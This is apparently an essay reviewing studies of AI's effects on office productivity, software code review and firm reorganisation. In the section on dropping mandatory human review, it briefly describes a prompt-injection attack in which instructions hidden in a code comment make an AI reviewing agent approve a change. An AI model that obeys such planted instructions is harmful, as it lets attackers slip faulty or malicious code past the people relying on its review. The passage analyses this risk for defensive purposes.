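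The Department for Business and Trade published its own evaluation in 2025, covering 1,000 Copilot licences over roughly the same months. Most users were satisfied. The department also compared users with non-users on set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better, and wrote emails slightly faster. They made slides faster but worse, and analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive.

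The department's evaluation does not establish that Copilot failed. The department admitted that productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on it. Civil servants could well have saved 26 minutes a day while their departments produced the same policies and answered the same letters. They could also have overestimated the saving, since people notice how quickly a draft appears more readily than how long they spend correcting it. Neither evaluation can show how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

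### Workslop

Time savings can also disappear when one person saves time by making more work for someone else. Suppose an analyst has AI write a five-page briefing that never says which option to choose. The analyst saves an hour, but the manager spends two working out what the briefing means and then asks for a new one. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, popularised the name *workslop* for AI-written material that looks finished but leaves the real work to the reader.

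In the article's survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. Those employees reported spending nearly two hours on each case, at an estimated cost of $186 a month per person. At that rate, workslop would affect about 4,000 people in a company of 10,000 and cost the company about $9 million a year.

This is weak evidence. Respondents decided for themselves which documents counted as workslop, often without knowing who or what had written them, and then guessed how long they had spent on each. The cost estimate multiplies these guesses together and leaves out any time the senders saved. The survey also makes no comparison with the period before AI, when offices produced bad memos too. BetterUp, which took part in the research, sells coaching to employers and so stands to gain from the problem.

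The Copilot trial partly tests for workslop. If people with Copilot had flooded their colleagues with text, they would probably have finished many more documents, and they did not. The companion report found that they created modestly more documents and read other people's more often, but this could reflect useful sharing as easily as clutter. The trial did not follow the recipients, who would have borne most of the burden. A proper study of workslop would randomly assign AI to some teams and measure how long the other teams spend on what they receive.

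### Advice built into the job

Larger gains are possible without a reorganisation, at least in some jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. The AI assistant followed each customer chat, suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions. The developers had trained the assistant on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

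Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for the least experienced, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and did slightly worse work. The company introduced the tool gradually rather than by lottery, so the researchers compared agents who already had it with those still waiting. During outages, agents who had been using the tool still worked faster than they had before getting it, which suggests they had learned from it.

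The number of problems solved is a much closer measure of final output than hours spent on email. The assistant also gave agents advice when they needed it, whereas Copilot users had to work out for themselves where the tool would help. But support work is unusually easy to speed up in this way, because agents handle one chat after another, mostly alone, and the company counts the results. The study fits the explanation from the Copilot trial, since agents could act on the advice without asking colleagues to change anything.

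The assistant gave all agents good answers that only the best agents had known, without changing who did what. This corrected what may have been a dysfunction. But if customers keep calling because a billing screen confuses them, faster answers could shorten the queue and make fixing the screen less urgent. The researchers measured the agents rather than the product, so their results don't show whether this happened.

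### Whether no visible change means entrenchment

A sceptic could argue that Copilot entrenched bad habits. Workers in Microsoft's trial had been spending more than a quarter of a typical week on email, some of it presumably sent because nobody was sure who was responsible for what. With Copilot, regular users got through the same number of conversations in about a third less time. That may have made the confusion over responsibilities easier to tolerate, as with the café office's faster signatures.

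This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. Dillon and colleagues could not read the emails, so they don't know how many were unnecessary. None of the other studies assessed whether the work they measured served its purpose before the AI arrived. These studies are therefore also a poor test of whether AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses.

Jobs may have stayed the same because the tools were new. Microsoft's trial took place in Copilot's first year, when almost no company had a plan for reorganising around generative AI. Use is still patchy. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes American adoption as "widespread but shallow", because fewer than half of workers use generative AI within most occupations and tasks. The figures come from nearly 14,000 workers surveyed between August 2025 and May 2026, according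 to an article of the same title from the think tank Equitable Growth. But companies had already had three years to make use of chatbots by the time of the executive survey. Each further year without a visible effect makes newness a less convincing explanation for assistants, though not for agents, which have had much less time.

Or the jobs may have stayed the same because they already worked well. An accountant whose month-end procedure works has no reason to redesign it just because emails are quicker to draft. Saving an hour and leaving everything else alone is then the right response, though the gain is small. Something like this is probably true of many of the workplaces in these studies, since it would be strange if most office work served no purpose.

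The prediction that assistants would change little on their own has held up fairly well, except in customer support, but the claim that they entrench dysfunction remains unproven. An employer could test that claim with little effort by choosing a regular document, such as a monthly report that takes three days to write, and asking before introducing AI who reads it and what they decide based on it. If nobody uses the report, but the office is still producing it a year later, now in half a day, AI has helped to preserve a useless task. To test the "too early" explanation, researchers would need to give AI to randomly chosen whole departments, rather than scattered individuals, and follow them for a couple of years. Departments in which everyone has the tool would have a fair chance to shorten their meetings or drop them.

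## Software companies that write code faster than they can review it

Software companies come closer to that test than most employers. Many have given AI to all their developers, and they keep records of who wrote each piece of code, who checked it and whether anyone later had to undo it.

A developer who wants to change a shared program works on a separate copy and saves the work in small steps called *commits*. When the change is ready, the developer opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add it to the main program. In *code review*, a colleague then reads the changed lines and approves them, comments or asks for corrections. After approval the developer merges the change, and the company later packages many merged changes into a *release* for customers. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can *revert* it, which restores the old code.

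*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) lists four purposes of code review: finding defects, keeping style consistent, spreading knowledge of the code and keeping the team aware of changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it. Older research suggests reviewers aren't very good at finding defects, since most of their comments concern style and small improvements. Czerwonka and colleagues at Microsoft titled their 2015 paper *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. Code review may therefore have been dysfunctional before AI, at least as a way of catching bugs.

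### An order to double merged pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The email named merged pull requests per engineer per month as the measure of progress. The company paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and set no limit on their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The paper does not name the company, which supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

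| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |

The company reached its target in April 2026, the tenth month. The order itself seems to have had little direct effect, because the numbers barely changed when the email went out. When a developer started using AI, their pull requests rose by about 12%, then kept rising with further use. At April 2026 levels of use, the total gain was about 1.5-fold.

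To get these figures, He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adoption, and adjusted for changes among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a 30% rise, while those coworkers' numbers rise by 15%. The estimated effect of AI is then 1.30 / 1.15, a gain of about 13%. Simply comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect, because early adopters already opened far more pull requests than everyone else.

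The rest of the doubling, beyond the 1.5-fold gain, came from a rise in early 2026 that affected all developers at once, whether or not they had any recorded AI use. AI may explain some of that rise too, since about a third of the supposed non-users had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. But two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average gain at just 14–18%, with wide margins of error. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The evidence that AI increased the number of pull requests is fairly strong, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

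The heaviest users roughly tripled their pull requests and the lightest gained nothing. This gain from continued use is especially hard to interpret, because developers with a lot to build will also use AI a lot.

### Fewer changes got a careful human reading

Pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The institution in the first section's example of writers and reviewers could hire reviewers, review less or redesign the process, and this company did some of each. More developers took on reviews, reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes, and AI tools reviewed most of the code.

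People reviewed more pull requests than before, although the table shows that they reviewed a smaller percentage. Of every 100 pull requests before the order, humans reviewed 89 and commented on 39. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before the order, and humans reviewed about 211 of them and commented on about 65. The number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

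The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A developer seems to do a fairly fixed amount of careful reading each month. AI greatly increased the amount of code without reducing that reading.

Careful review did not get faster either. The slowest tenth of pull requests with human comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the worst point and 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall figure recovered sooner because more changes were merged without a human comment. A manager who looked only at that figure would have concluded that the bottleneck had gone away.

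### Whether the extra changes were real work

Goodhart's law is a reason to distrust any number that managers have asked people to double. Pull requests got bigger, and the share with ten or fewer lines fell from 31% to 22%, which suggests that developers did not inflate the count by splitting changes into smaller ones, the easiest way to do so. Chores such as updating documentation did not account for most of the increase either. For the same developers, pull requests for new features grew 2.1-fold and those for bug fixes 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. People worked about one extra day a month and did somewhat more outside normal hours, but extra days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

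These checks make cheating unlikely, but they don't show that the extra code was worth writing. AI tools tend to produce long-winded code, so more lines don't necessarily mean more functionality. He and colleagues also had no access to the company's task-tracking system, so they could not check whether projects finished sooner.

Spending on Claude Code rose faster than output, increasing twentyfold from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. That is about $19 per pull request, which is still little compared with a developer's wages. The reviewer's time costs more and isn't included in that figure.

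Some companies have gone further and treat AI spending as a sign of productivity. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets, and that an employee at Meta built a dashboard where colleagues competed to use the most tokens. The paper tests the idea on 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes software for developers. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, commits rose by only about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy-spending weeks used at least 39 times as many tokens as light ones. Some of the tokens presumably went on useful planning and research that never became a commit, but a manager can't tell that from the token count.

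### Old code and an early slowdown

At the company that ordered the doubling, the gains were much larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated increase was 12%, which He and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation.

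AI changed old code the least, even though old code probably contains most of the accumulated bad decisions. This is some evidence against the idea that AI exposes dysfunction. If newer projects progress much faster, managers may also find it easier to leave the old ones alone.

The age of the code may help explain why AI slowed developers down in a well-known trial from early 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly decided whether experienced developers could use AI for each task on their own open-source projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. DORA cited this trial to show how badly developers judge their own speed.

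That result is now out of date. METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they would hate to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit and keep people.

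Anyone who still cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about AI coding is describing tools that developers have since replaced.

### The same bottleneck at other companies

One company with an unlimited AI budget may not be typical. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from January 2021 to March 2026 for 718 firms on the same analytics platform. It compares firms that adopted AI earlier with those that adopted it later or not at all. The comparison assumes that the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths, which is plausible because security checks and purchasing take much longer at some firms than at others.

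After firms adopted AI agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton measured completed work by counting the tasks that each firm marked as finished once the code was in use. They found a small increase that could easily be due to chance, and they could rule out an increase larger than 12%. They found no sign that the tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain.

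Reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, more changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. At the company that ordered the doubling, AI-written pull requests also waited longer, but they needed no more rounds of revision than others, and many changes bypassed human review. That may be one reason its numbers rose so much more. The two results also conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues counted pull requests and could not measure completed work, so a company could double its pull requests while completing little more work.

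Chen and Stratton found no clear effect on jobs either. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total employment, but their estimate for engineers alone was too imprecise to exclude a loss of up to 13.8%.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, through three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take on a whole task and submit the result as a pull request. The table shows the estimated effect of each generation about six months after adoption.

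| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

The paper's headline finding is that AI raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Both figures are sums across the table's rows. The 30% includes nothing for autonomous agents, because they can't publish releases themselves and Demirer and colleagues had no good way to isolate their contribution to releases. A fairer comparison leaves those agents out of both figures. Commits then rose by about 145% and releases by 30%, so the percentage increase in releases was about a fifth of the increase in commits.

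The study counts each developer equally, however much they normally write, which pushes the averages up. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. People also tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, which could also inflate the estimates. To test this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a popular non-AI tool, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Some of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker, but even if it were all due to timing, most of the effect of interactive agents would remain.

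A count of releases also treats a release with one small fix the same as one with ten new features, so the 30% is too low if AI lets developers put more into each release. App store data provide a rough check on whether users benefited. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Few people are using most of the new apps, perhaps because the apps are bad or because people have no time to discover them.

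### Why more code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with an economic model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. A pull request, for example, combines commits with the work of checking them. How much extra commits help depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, so a car factory with twice as many car bodies but no extra wheels can't sell more cars. If it is high, plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. The estimate for software is 0.25, which is fairly close to the car factory's zero.

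If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the model multiplies the next stage's output by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output relative to human effort. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. Assume for simplicity that AI and human effort have equal weights, so that θ is 0.5. Doubling the AI effort then gives

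(0.5 × 2^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21,

or 21% more output. With unlimited AI effort, the first term disappears, which leaves 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26. The first doubling therefore delivers 21%, and all further AI effort, however great, adds only another five percentage points.

The equal weights are only an illustration. The best-fitting weight for the earlier stage is about 0.75, which gives gains of 43% for a doubling and 59% for unlimited AI effort. These are gains at a single stage, but code goes through five more stages before it is released to customers. Applying the formula five times in a row reduces the maximum gain in releases to about 9%, even if code is unlimited and free.

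The measured effect of autocomplete on releases was 10%, very close to this limit, but the match doesn't independently support the model because Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to fit the autocomplete figures. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice what the model allows for a tool that only writes code. This suggests that agents also help with the later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. If so, the bottleneck can ease as AI improves.

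The model also holds human effort fixed at every stage, whereas a sensible manager would move people from writing to reviewing. The paper describes the model as highly stylised, so the exact limits deserve little trust.

### The case for dropping mandatory human review

Monperrus argues that companies should no longer require a human to review every change. When an agent has written hundreds of lines, the human reviewer tends to approve them because they look right and the tests pass. The review then delays the change without properly checking it. Monperrus would have a separate agent review routine changes and call in a human when its confidence is low or the risk is high. People would still decide on new designs and on code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

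AI reviewers have become good enough to make this a serious proposal. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 past changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had later confirmed. The agents were not told that the changes contained bugs. The best agent identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for the best model from five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that human review had missed and people discovered only after the change was merged.

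There is also some evidence that human review of AI code turns into a formality. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked at 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests on GitHub. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and requests for changes fell by half. Written comments fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Over the same months, reviewers of human-written code in the same projects became less likely to approve it.

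Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were getting used to approving. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely as before. This argument is weak because the agents improved during the study, and a reviewer who reads just as closely will write fewer comments if the code has fewer faults. Yu and colleagues admit that they had no direct measure of code quality, so their figures could mean either that reviewers had stopped reading or that they were finding fewer faults.

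### The case for keeping it

A company that replaces human reviewers with a more accurate AI reviewer can still ship more bugs if it also writes more code. Suppose human reviewers catch half of all bugs, an AI reviewer catches 72%, and the company triples its code output, which raises the number of bugs from 100 a month to 300. Human reviewers used to miss 50 bugs a month, and the AI reviewer now misses 84. The share of bugs missed has fallen from 50% to 28%, but customers run into more of them. If humans and the AI both reviewed every change and their misses were independent, only 42 would slip through.

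In practice, an AI review followed by a human one may catch fewer problems than two independent checks would. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. A human who reads the AI's review first may look only at the code it flags. The human check is probably more useful if the reviewer reads the code before seeing the AI's comments.

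The AI reviewers in the test also did worst in conditions that resemble those at the company with the doubling order. They missed more bugs in large, mixed changes and when the fault depended on a distant part of the program. On 800 tasks from a large company's private code, their performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because finding more of those bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Some agents also relied on misleading comments in the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written change was 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes.

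Monperrus acknowledges other risks. If the same kind of model writes and reviews the code, it may overlook its own typical mistakes. Using different models helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. An attacker can also hide instructions in a proposed change, such as in a code comment, to make the reviewing agent approve it. Even a careless human reviewer wouldn't follow such instructions, but nobody has a complete defence against this attack on agents.

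Spreading knowledge may be the purpose of code review that is hardest to replace. Monperrus suggests, correctly, that agents can write an explanation of every change, better than a busy colleague would, but nobody has to read it. Review requires at least one other person to understand the change, which matters when the program fails after its author has left. Monperrus concedes that teams could lose informal conversations, and recommends mentoring and pair programming to compensate. Those also take developers' time, so some of the promised savings would disappear.

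### What flat revert rates can miss

Quality did not visibly fall at the doubling company, which is the best evidence that the company lost nothing by reviewing less. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes opened bug fixes somewhat more often in the following two weeks, but they also opened new features more often, which suggests they were simply busier. He and colleagues reasonably conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, and this counts against the more alarming predictions about AI-written code.

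Other evidence from open-source projects is similar. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that merged changes from five coding agents had warning signs of security problems no more often than those written by people, and needed no more follow-up work per line.

But the odds that somebody later reverted a change were about 2.6 times as high for the worst agent as for the best, so a company's experience may depend on which agent it buys.

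Reverts are a crude measure of quality. A developer reverts a change only after somebody notices it has done harm and decides that undoing it is easier than fixing it. Security holes can go unnoticed for years, and code that is merely confusing never gets reverted. The study by He and colleagues had no records of outages or customer complaints. Its measure of follow-up fixes counted only those made by the same author in the same repository within two weeks, so it missed any bug that a colleague fixed or that surfaced a month later.

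A flat revert rate can also hide a growing number of reverts. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold at the level of AI use in April 2026. Pull requests grew faster, so the rate looks healthy, but the company still had more failed changes to deal with. The 2.6-fold growth in bug fixes is harder to interpret. Developers may have been clearing old faults, which would be a benefit of AI, or repairing new ones. The company's task-tracking records could probably show which.

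### Redesign or workaround

Even before the order, reviewers at this company approved about half of all pull requests without comment. Some had surely read the code and found nothing wrong. Others were probably signing because the process required a signature, like the two idle officers in the café office. AI gave the company a good opportunity to find out which reviewers were reading the code.

The figures suggest that the company missed the opportunity. The share of pull requests with silent approvals stayed at about half, while the share with written comments fell from 39% to 21%. A company that wanted to make the most of its reviewers would have let AI handle the changes that people were approving silently and saved human attention for those that needed discussion. Somebody with authority must have approved the AI reviewers, but that change in process looks more like a workaround for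 the review queue than a decision about what human review is for.

Letting some changes skip human review could still become a sensible redesign. He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes qualify, set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and track the code that no human has read. A company could also have experienced developers thoroughly review a small random sample of the changes that only AI has approved. If they find almost nothing serious, the old requirement for human review was mostly a waste of time. If they regularly find serious faults, the company has been saving time by putting its customers at risk, and it will learn this before the faults cause an outage.

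Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer also recommends making teams smaller and moving resources to the late stages where work piles up, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Moving resources follows directly from the evidence, but shrinking teams carries a risk, because a smaller team has fewer people who know the code well enough to review it. Smaller teams make sense if the developers who leave them take over some of the checking, but if the company just cuts their jobs, the queue for careful review will probably get longer.

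## Companies that reorganised work around AI

Some companies have changed people's jobs to suit AI, rather than just giving them a tool. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) catalogues nearly 300 uses of AI, based on 66 interviews that the company's economists Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory conducted at 58 American companies that use Anthropic's Claude models. The companies range from startups built around AI to century-old firms, and include hedge funds, trucking companies and publishers. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the economists chose them for variety rather than to represent the economy. Their main finding is that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's work.

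### Orders from above and experiments from below

Anthropic describes three patterns: managers order automation from above, employees experiment from below, or the company reorganises around AI.

One company whose management ordered automation introduced an AI tool for approving documents, according to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu). Managers hoped the tool would double each reviewer's output and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90%. It seemed capable of this, but managers struggled to persuade reviewers to take on twice the workload. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes while others still needed more than ten, and managers considered handing out gift cards to speed up reviews.

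The café office's log had the same problem. A reviewer who takes two minutes may be using the tool well or approving whatever it suggests, and one who takes ten may be slow or may be the only person still reading the documents. A manager should find out why review times differ before paying people to be quick.

*AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), AI Founders' Czech account of the interviews, reports that one law firm's centrally built automations became "zombie" apps that their intended users mostly ignored. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times) reports in *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026) that some companies shelved automation that worked, or went back to doing the job by hand, because staff objected or the work ended up unevenly divided.

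Bottom-up experiments start with people who have a problem to solve. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, built software to monitor filtration rates and knew it was written in Python only because Claude said so. One team replaced a $10,000-a-year product with its own tool for tracking deals, and another rebuilt an old application that would have cost $250,000 to replace. But someone has to maintain homemade software, often after its author has moved on. The operations director of a large law firm wanted to build a recruitment dashboard but dropped the idea after comparing the upkeep with the $30 to $100 a month that commercial software costs.

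These experiments seldom change procedures that several people share. An operations director at a hotel-services company told the interviewers that an individual has no authority to change how the work is done. Microsoft's Copilot trial suggests the same limit, since workers changed how they handled email but not meetings.

Some companies that reorganised merged the roles of product manager, designer, developer and tester, so that one person could handle most of a product's development. Others put one person in charge of a customer from first contact through to later support. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would call these system solutions, because they bring a benefit only if several jobs change together. By contrast, one equipment manufacturer could easily use AI to translate its product's interface into ten languages, but abandoned the feature because it had no support staff who spoke them.

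### What the companies gained

| Reported result | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| More output, better quality or new products | 55% |
| Lower costs | 19% |
| A direct benefit to workers | 7% |
| None so far, or none known | 19% |

These percentages cover the uses whose results an interviewee described. They count uses, not companies or money, so a tool that saves one person ten minutes counts as much as a rebuilt department. In about half of the uses in the top row, people did existing work faster, and in the other half they did it better or made something new. The direct benefit to workers was almost always less tedious work. Workers got more time off in only 1% of uses, which is at most three uses.

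Checking AI output was a common problem. AI produced no value in 19% of cases, including about 5 percentage points where checking used up all the time the AI had saved. AI Founders also cites a count of the obstacles interviewees mentioned. The most common was having too much AI output to check, with 49 mentions, then employee resistance with 43 and the need for expert review and testing with 42. Regulation had four mentions. So the problem software developers have with code review seems to be common in other kinds of work too.

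The uses with the highest reported value tended to be those for which companies had created new roles, rebuilt approval procedures, or shrunk or rebuilt whole departments. Help with slides and quick questions about data required almost no change and brought little benefit.

### A builder and a law firm

Project managers at a construction company used to phone every building site each morning and compile a daily progress report for the client. An AI agent now does this, and the managers spend the time talking to clients about more important matters. The company redesigned the work by changing who does what, rather than just speeding up the old routine.

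It is harder to say whether the company removed a dysfunction. If project managers are there to keep projects on track and clients informed, it helps to give them time with clients instead of a morning of clerical work. But the calls may also have been how they heard about problems. A foreman might say on the phone, but not in a progress update, that a subcontractor is about to walk off the job. Losing that information is a plausible risk, since something similar seems to have happened in the older American factories. And if clients never read the daily report, the company has automated useless work. It could check both possibilities by comparing delays and disputes before and after the change, and by asking clients what they do with the report.

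At the law firm, AI could write first drafts of some legal documents, so junior lawyers no longer had to write them from scratch. But a lawyer who has never written such a document may be unable to tell whether the AI's version is any good. The firm changed its procedure so that junior and senior lawyers review and correct the AI's drafts together.

This is one of the few examples of an institution protecting a skill that AI was about to erode. Hartzog and Silbey treat such erosion as close to inevitable, but the firm noticed the threat early and someone with authority acted on it. AI threatened to create a new fault here rather than expose an old one, because drafting had also been training junior lawyers. The remedy uses senior lawyers' time, which companies lack when there is too much AI output to check. Nobody yet knows whether correcting drafts teaches as much as writing them, and the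 firm will find out only in several years, when today's juniors have to review drafts alone.

### Long documents and hidden hours

Employees also described "Claude grenades" in the interviews. A few heavy users handed the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions or used Claude to email the whole company, and one colleague refused to read their AI emails. These are complaints about workslop, but they are more specific than the survey behind that term. A chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions, which is worse than a long email because a reader in a hurry would have believed the forecast.

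Workers may hinder redesign by hiding how AI has changed their work from the people who could reorganise it. An executive found that employees didn't want to reveal how much time AI saved them because they hoped to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. A legal assistant refused to share his prompts after two partners at his firm praised his letters and asked how he wrote them.

Employees had good reasons to be wary of cooperating. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two had cut jobs because of automation, but five had dismissed people who firmly resisted using AI. Experts often had to write the prompts and check the results for systems meant to replace them, and one compared cooperating to building his own coffin. An employee who admits that a two-day task now takes an hour will probably be given more work.

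Some managers have responded by watching more closely. One supervisor starts each day with an AI-generated report on every employee's workload and errors, and can immediately ask why someone slowed down in a particular hour. CEPS hoped such records would show which ways of planning work drive people to leave. This supervisor uses them to question individuals, which gives employees more reason to hide the time they save and teaches the company little about its procedures. The company would probably learn more by promising employees that they can keep part of any saved time they report, and it would lose nothing it has today.

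Workers who hide the time they save also complicate the studies of office assistants. Few chatbot users in the Danish survey said they took longer breaks, but someone who hides saved time from an employer may hide it from a researcher too. The economists could still be right that output barely changed. Some of the gain may have gone to workers as leisure, a benefit that doesn't appear in a company's accounts.

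### Six agent hours for every human hour

A month before publishing the customer interviews, Anthropic released a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The study used personnel records, agent logs, calendars, Slack messages and the scorecards managers fill in after job interviews. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), it also included interviews with 17 employees.

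AI agents' total hours at the company overtook employees' in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. Engineers' code commits grew fivefold in six months, sales representatives closed more sales each, and the company processed more contracts. The same employees produced more over time as they adopted new tools, so the increase does not just reflect better recruits.

Human attention became the bottleneck. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents in Claude sessions spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Even if the agents had worked instantly, the average session would have been only 1.25 times as fast. People also could not read everything their agents wrote. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that, at 250 words a minute, reading a week's output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal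 and policy teams, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

Employees responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as monitoring agents, writing their instructions, and having one agent sort other agents' requests. Meta-work's share of interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Part of this increase comes from the company's growth and changes in the jobs it hires for, but meeting time rose 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody.

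### Redesign or a new dysfunction

Anthropic has redesigned jobs. One product design team used to write short texts for the company's website, including the greetings that Claude's users see. In spring 2026 the team began using AI for this and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025.

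The idle agents probably aren't a dysfunction. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the paper never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A waiting agent costs little, and an office can be well run even if its printer is idle most of the day. If managers tried to reduce the 80%, employees could lower it by approving agents' requests without reading them.

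A better candidate is the way agents compete for employees' attention. One engineer complained that they ask for trivial and serious help with equal urgency, comparing them to children who are as upset about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. If employees answer requests in the order they arrive, important ones have to wait with the rest. Employees have started to build agents that sort these requests, so people at the company evidently know about the problem. Whether it lasts depends on how well those agents work.

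Wilmers and colleagues think meetings have increased because engineers now do more strategic work, which requires conversation. This is plausible, since somebody has to decide what all the agents should build. But meetings would also increase if people had to sort out duplicate or conflicting work by agents, and calendars don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the increase is mildly surprising if one expects AI to isolate people. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and some said they collaborated less with colleagues. Both findings could hold if engineers ask one another for help less often but meet more.

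There are also reasons to discount the gains in output. As at other software companies, a large increase in commits may lead to a much smaller increase in releases. Sales per representative are closer to final output, but strong demand would raise them even if AI didn't help the representatives. Longer hours also raise output per person. Some employees described development pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic that can last for weeks, with more than 90 hours of work a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder*.

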